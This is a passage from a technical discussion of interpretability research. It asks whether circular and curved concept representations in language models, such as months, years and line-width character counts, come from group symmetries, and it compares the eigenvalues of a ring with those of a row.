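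*Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) builds a similar structure into a model of an environment, where each action multiplies the state's coordinates by complex numbers of magnitude 1. These multiplications also commute, so taking the same actions in a different order leads to the same state.

### Families without a group

Many concepts have no obvious set of reversible moves. The move from "dog" to "mammal" can't be reversed, because "cat" also leads to "mammal". A perfectly balanced hierarchy would have symmetries that exchange whole branches, but real categories differ in size and their members occur in different contexts. Storan and colleagues therefore treat Park and colleagues' work on categorical concepts as complementary to their own theory.

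Other families have an order but no cycle, like the years on Karkada and colleagues' open curve. Berdnikov and Liokumovich mention another example, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026). A model that has to break lines at a fixed width represents its running character count on a curve, which attention heads twist to compare the count with the width. This twist can act like shifting many counts by the same amount. But the count can't go below zero, and a new line resets it from any value, which can't be reversed.

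These curves can arise without a group. If similarity declines smoothly with distance along any hidden variable, the main components are waves, and a straight row of items plotted on them forms a curve. The table compares seven items in a ring, where the last item is also a neighbour of the first, with seven items in a row with two ends. In both cases, each item has similarity 2 to itself, 1 to each neighbour and 0 to all others.

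| | Ring | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 4, 3.25, 3.25, 1.55, 1.55, 0.20, 0.20 | 3.85, 3.41, 2.77, 2, 1.23, 0.59, 0.15 |
| Waves | Whole cycles | Multiples of half a cycle |
| "Next" applied seven times | Returns to the start | Runs off the end |
| Step from last to first | Like any other | Missing |

The row's second and third components form a horseshoe when plotted. The gap between its ends is only about 1.4 times the longest step between neighbouring points, so it could easily be mistaken for a circle. Engels and colleagues list the years of the twentieth century among the circular features of GPT-2, although moving forward through the calendar never leads from 1999 back to 1900.

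Paired eigenvalues are a useful sign of a cycle, but the two eigenvalues in a real pair are unequal. The first two eigenvalues for the months in Storan and colleagues' data differ by a factor of 1.36. In the row above, which has no pairs, the second and third eigenvalues differ by a factor of only 1.23. The harmonics distinguish cycles better. In their first two planes, the months advance by close to 30 and 60 degrees per step, as a closed cycle of twelve requires.

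A causal effect is not specific to groups either. Wurgaft and colleagues steered answers just as smoothly along open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For both, distances along the curve of activations correlated at 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. An open curve has no step from the last member to the first. If a model used an action of Z_12, going from December to January would be no harder than going from May to June. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 82 percent of month questions for intervals of up to a year, and Feucht and colleagues report that most of its errors occur when the answer wraps around the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December".
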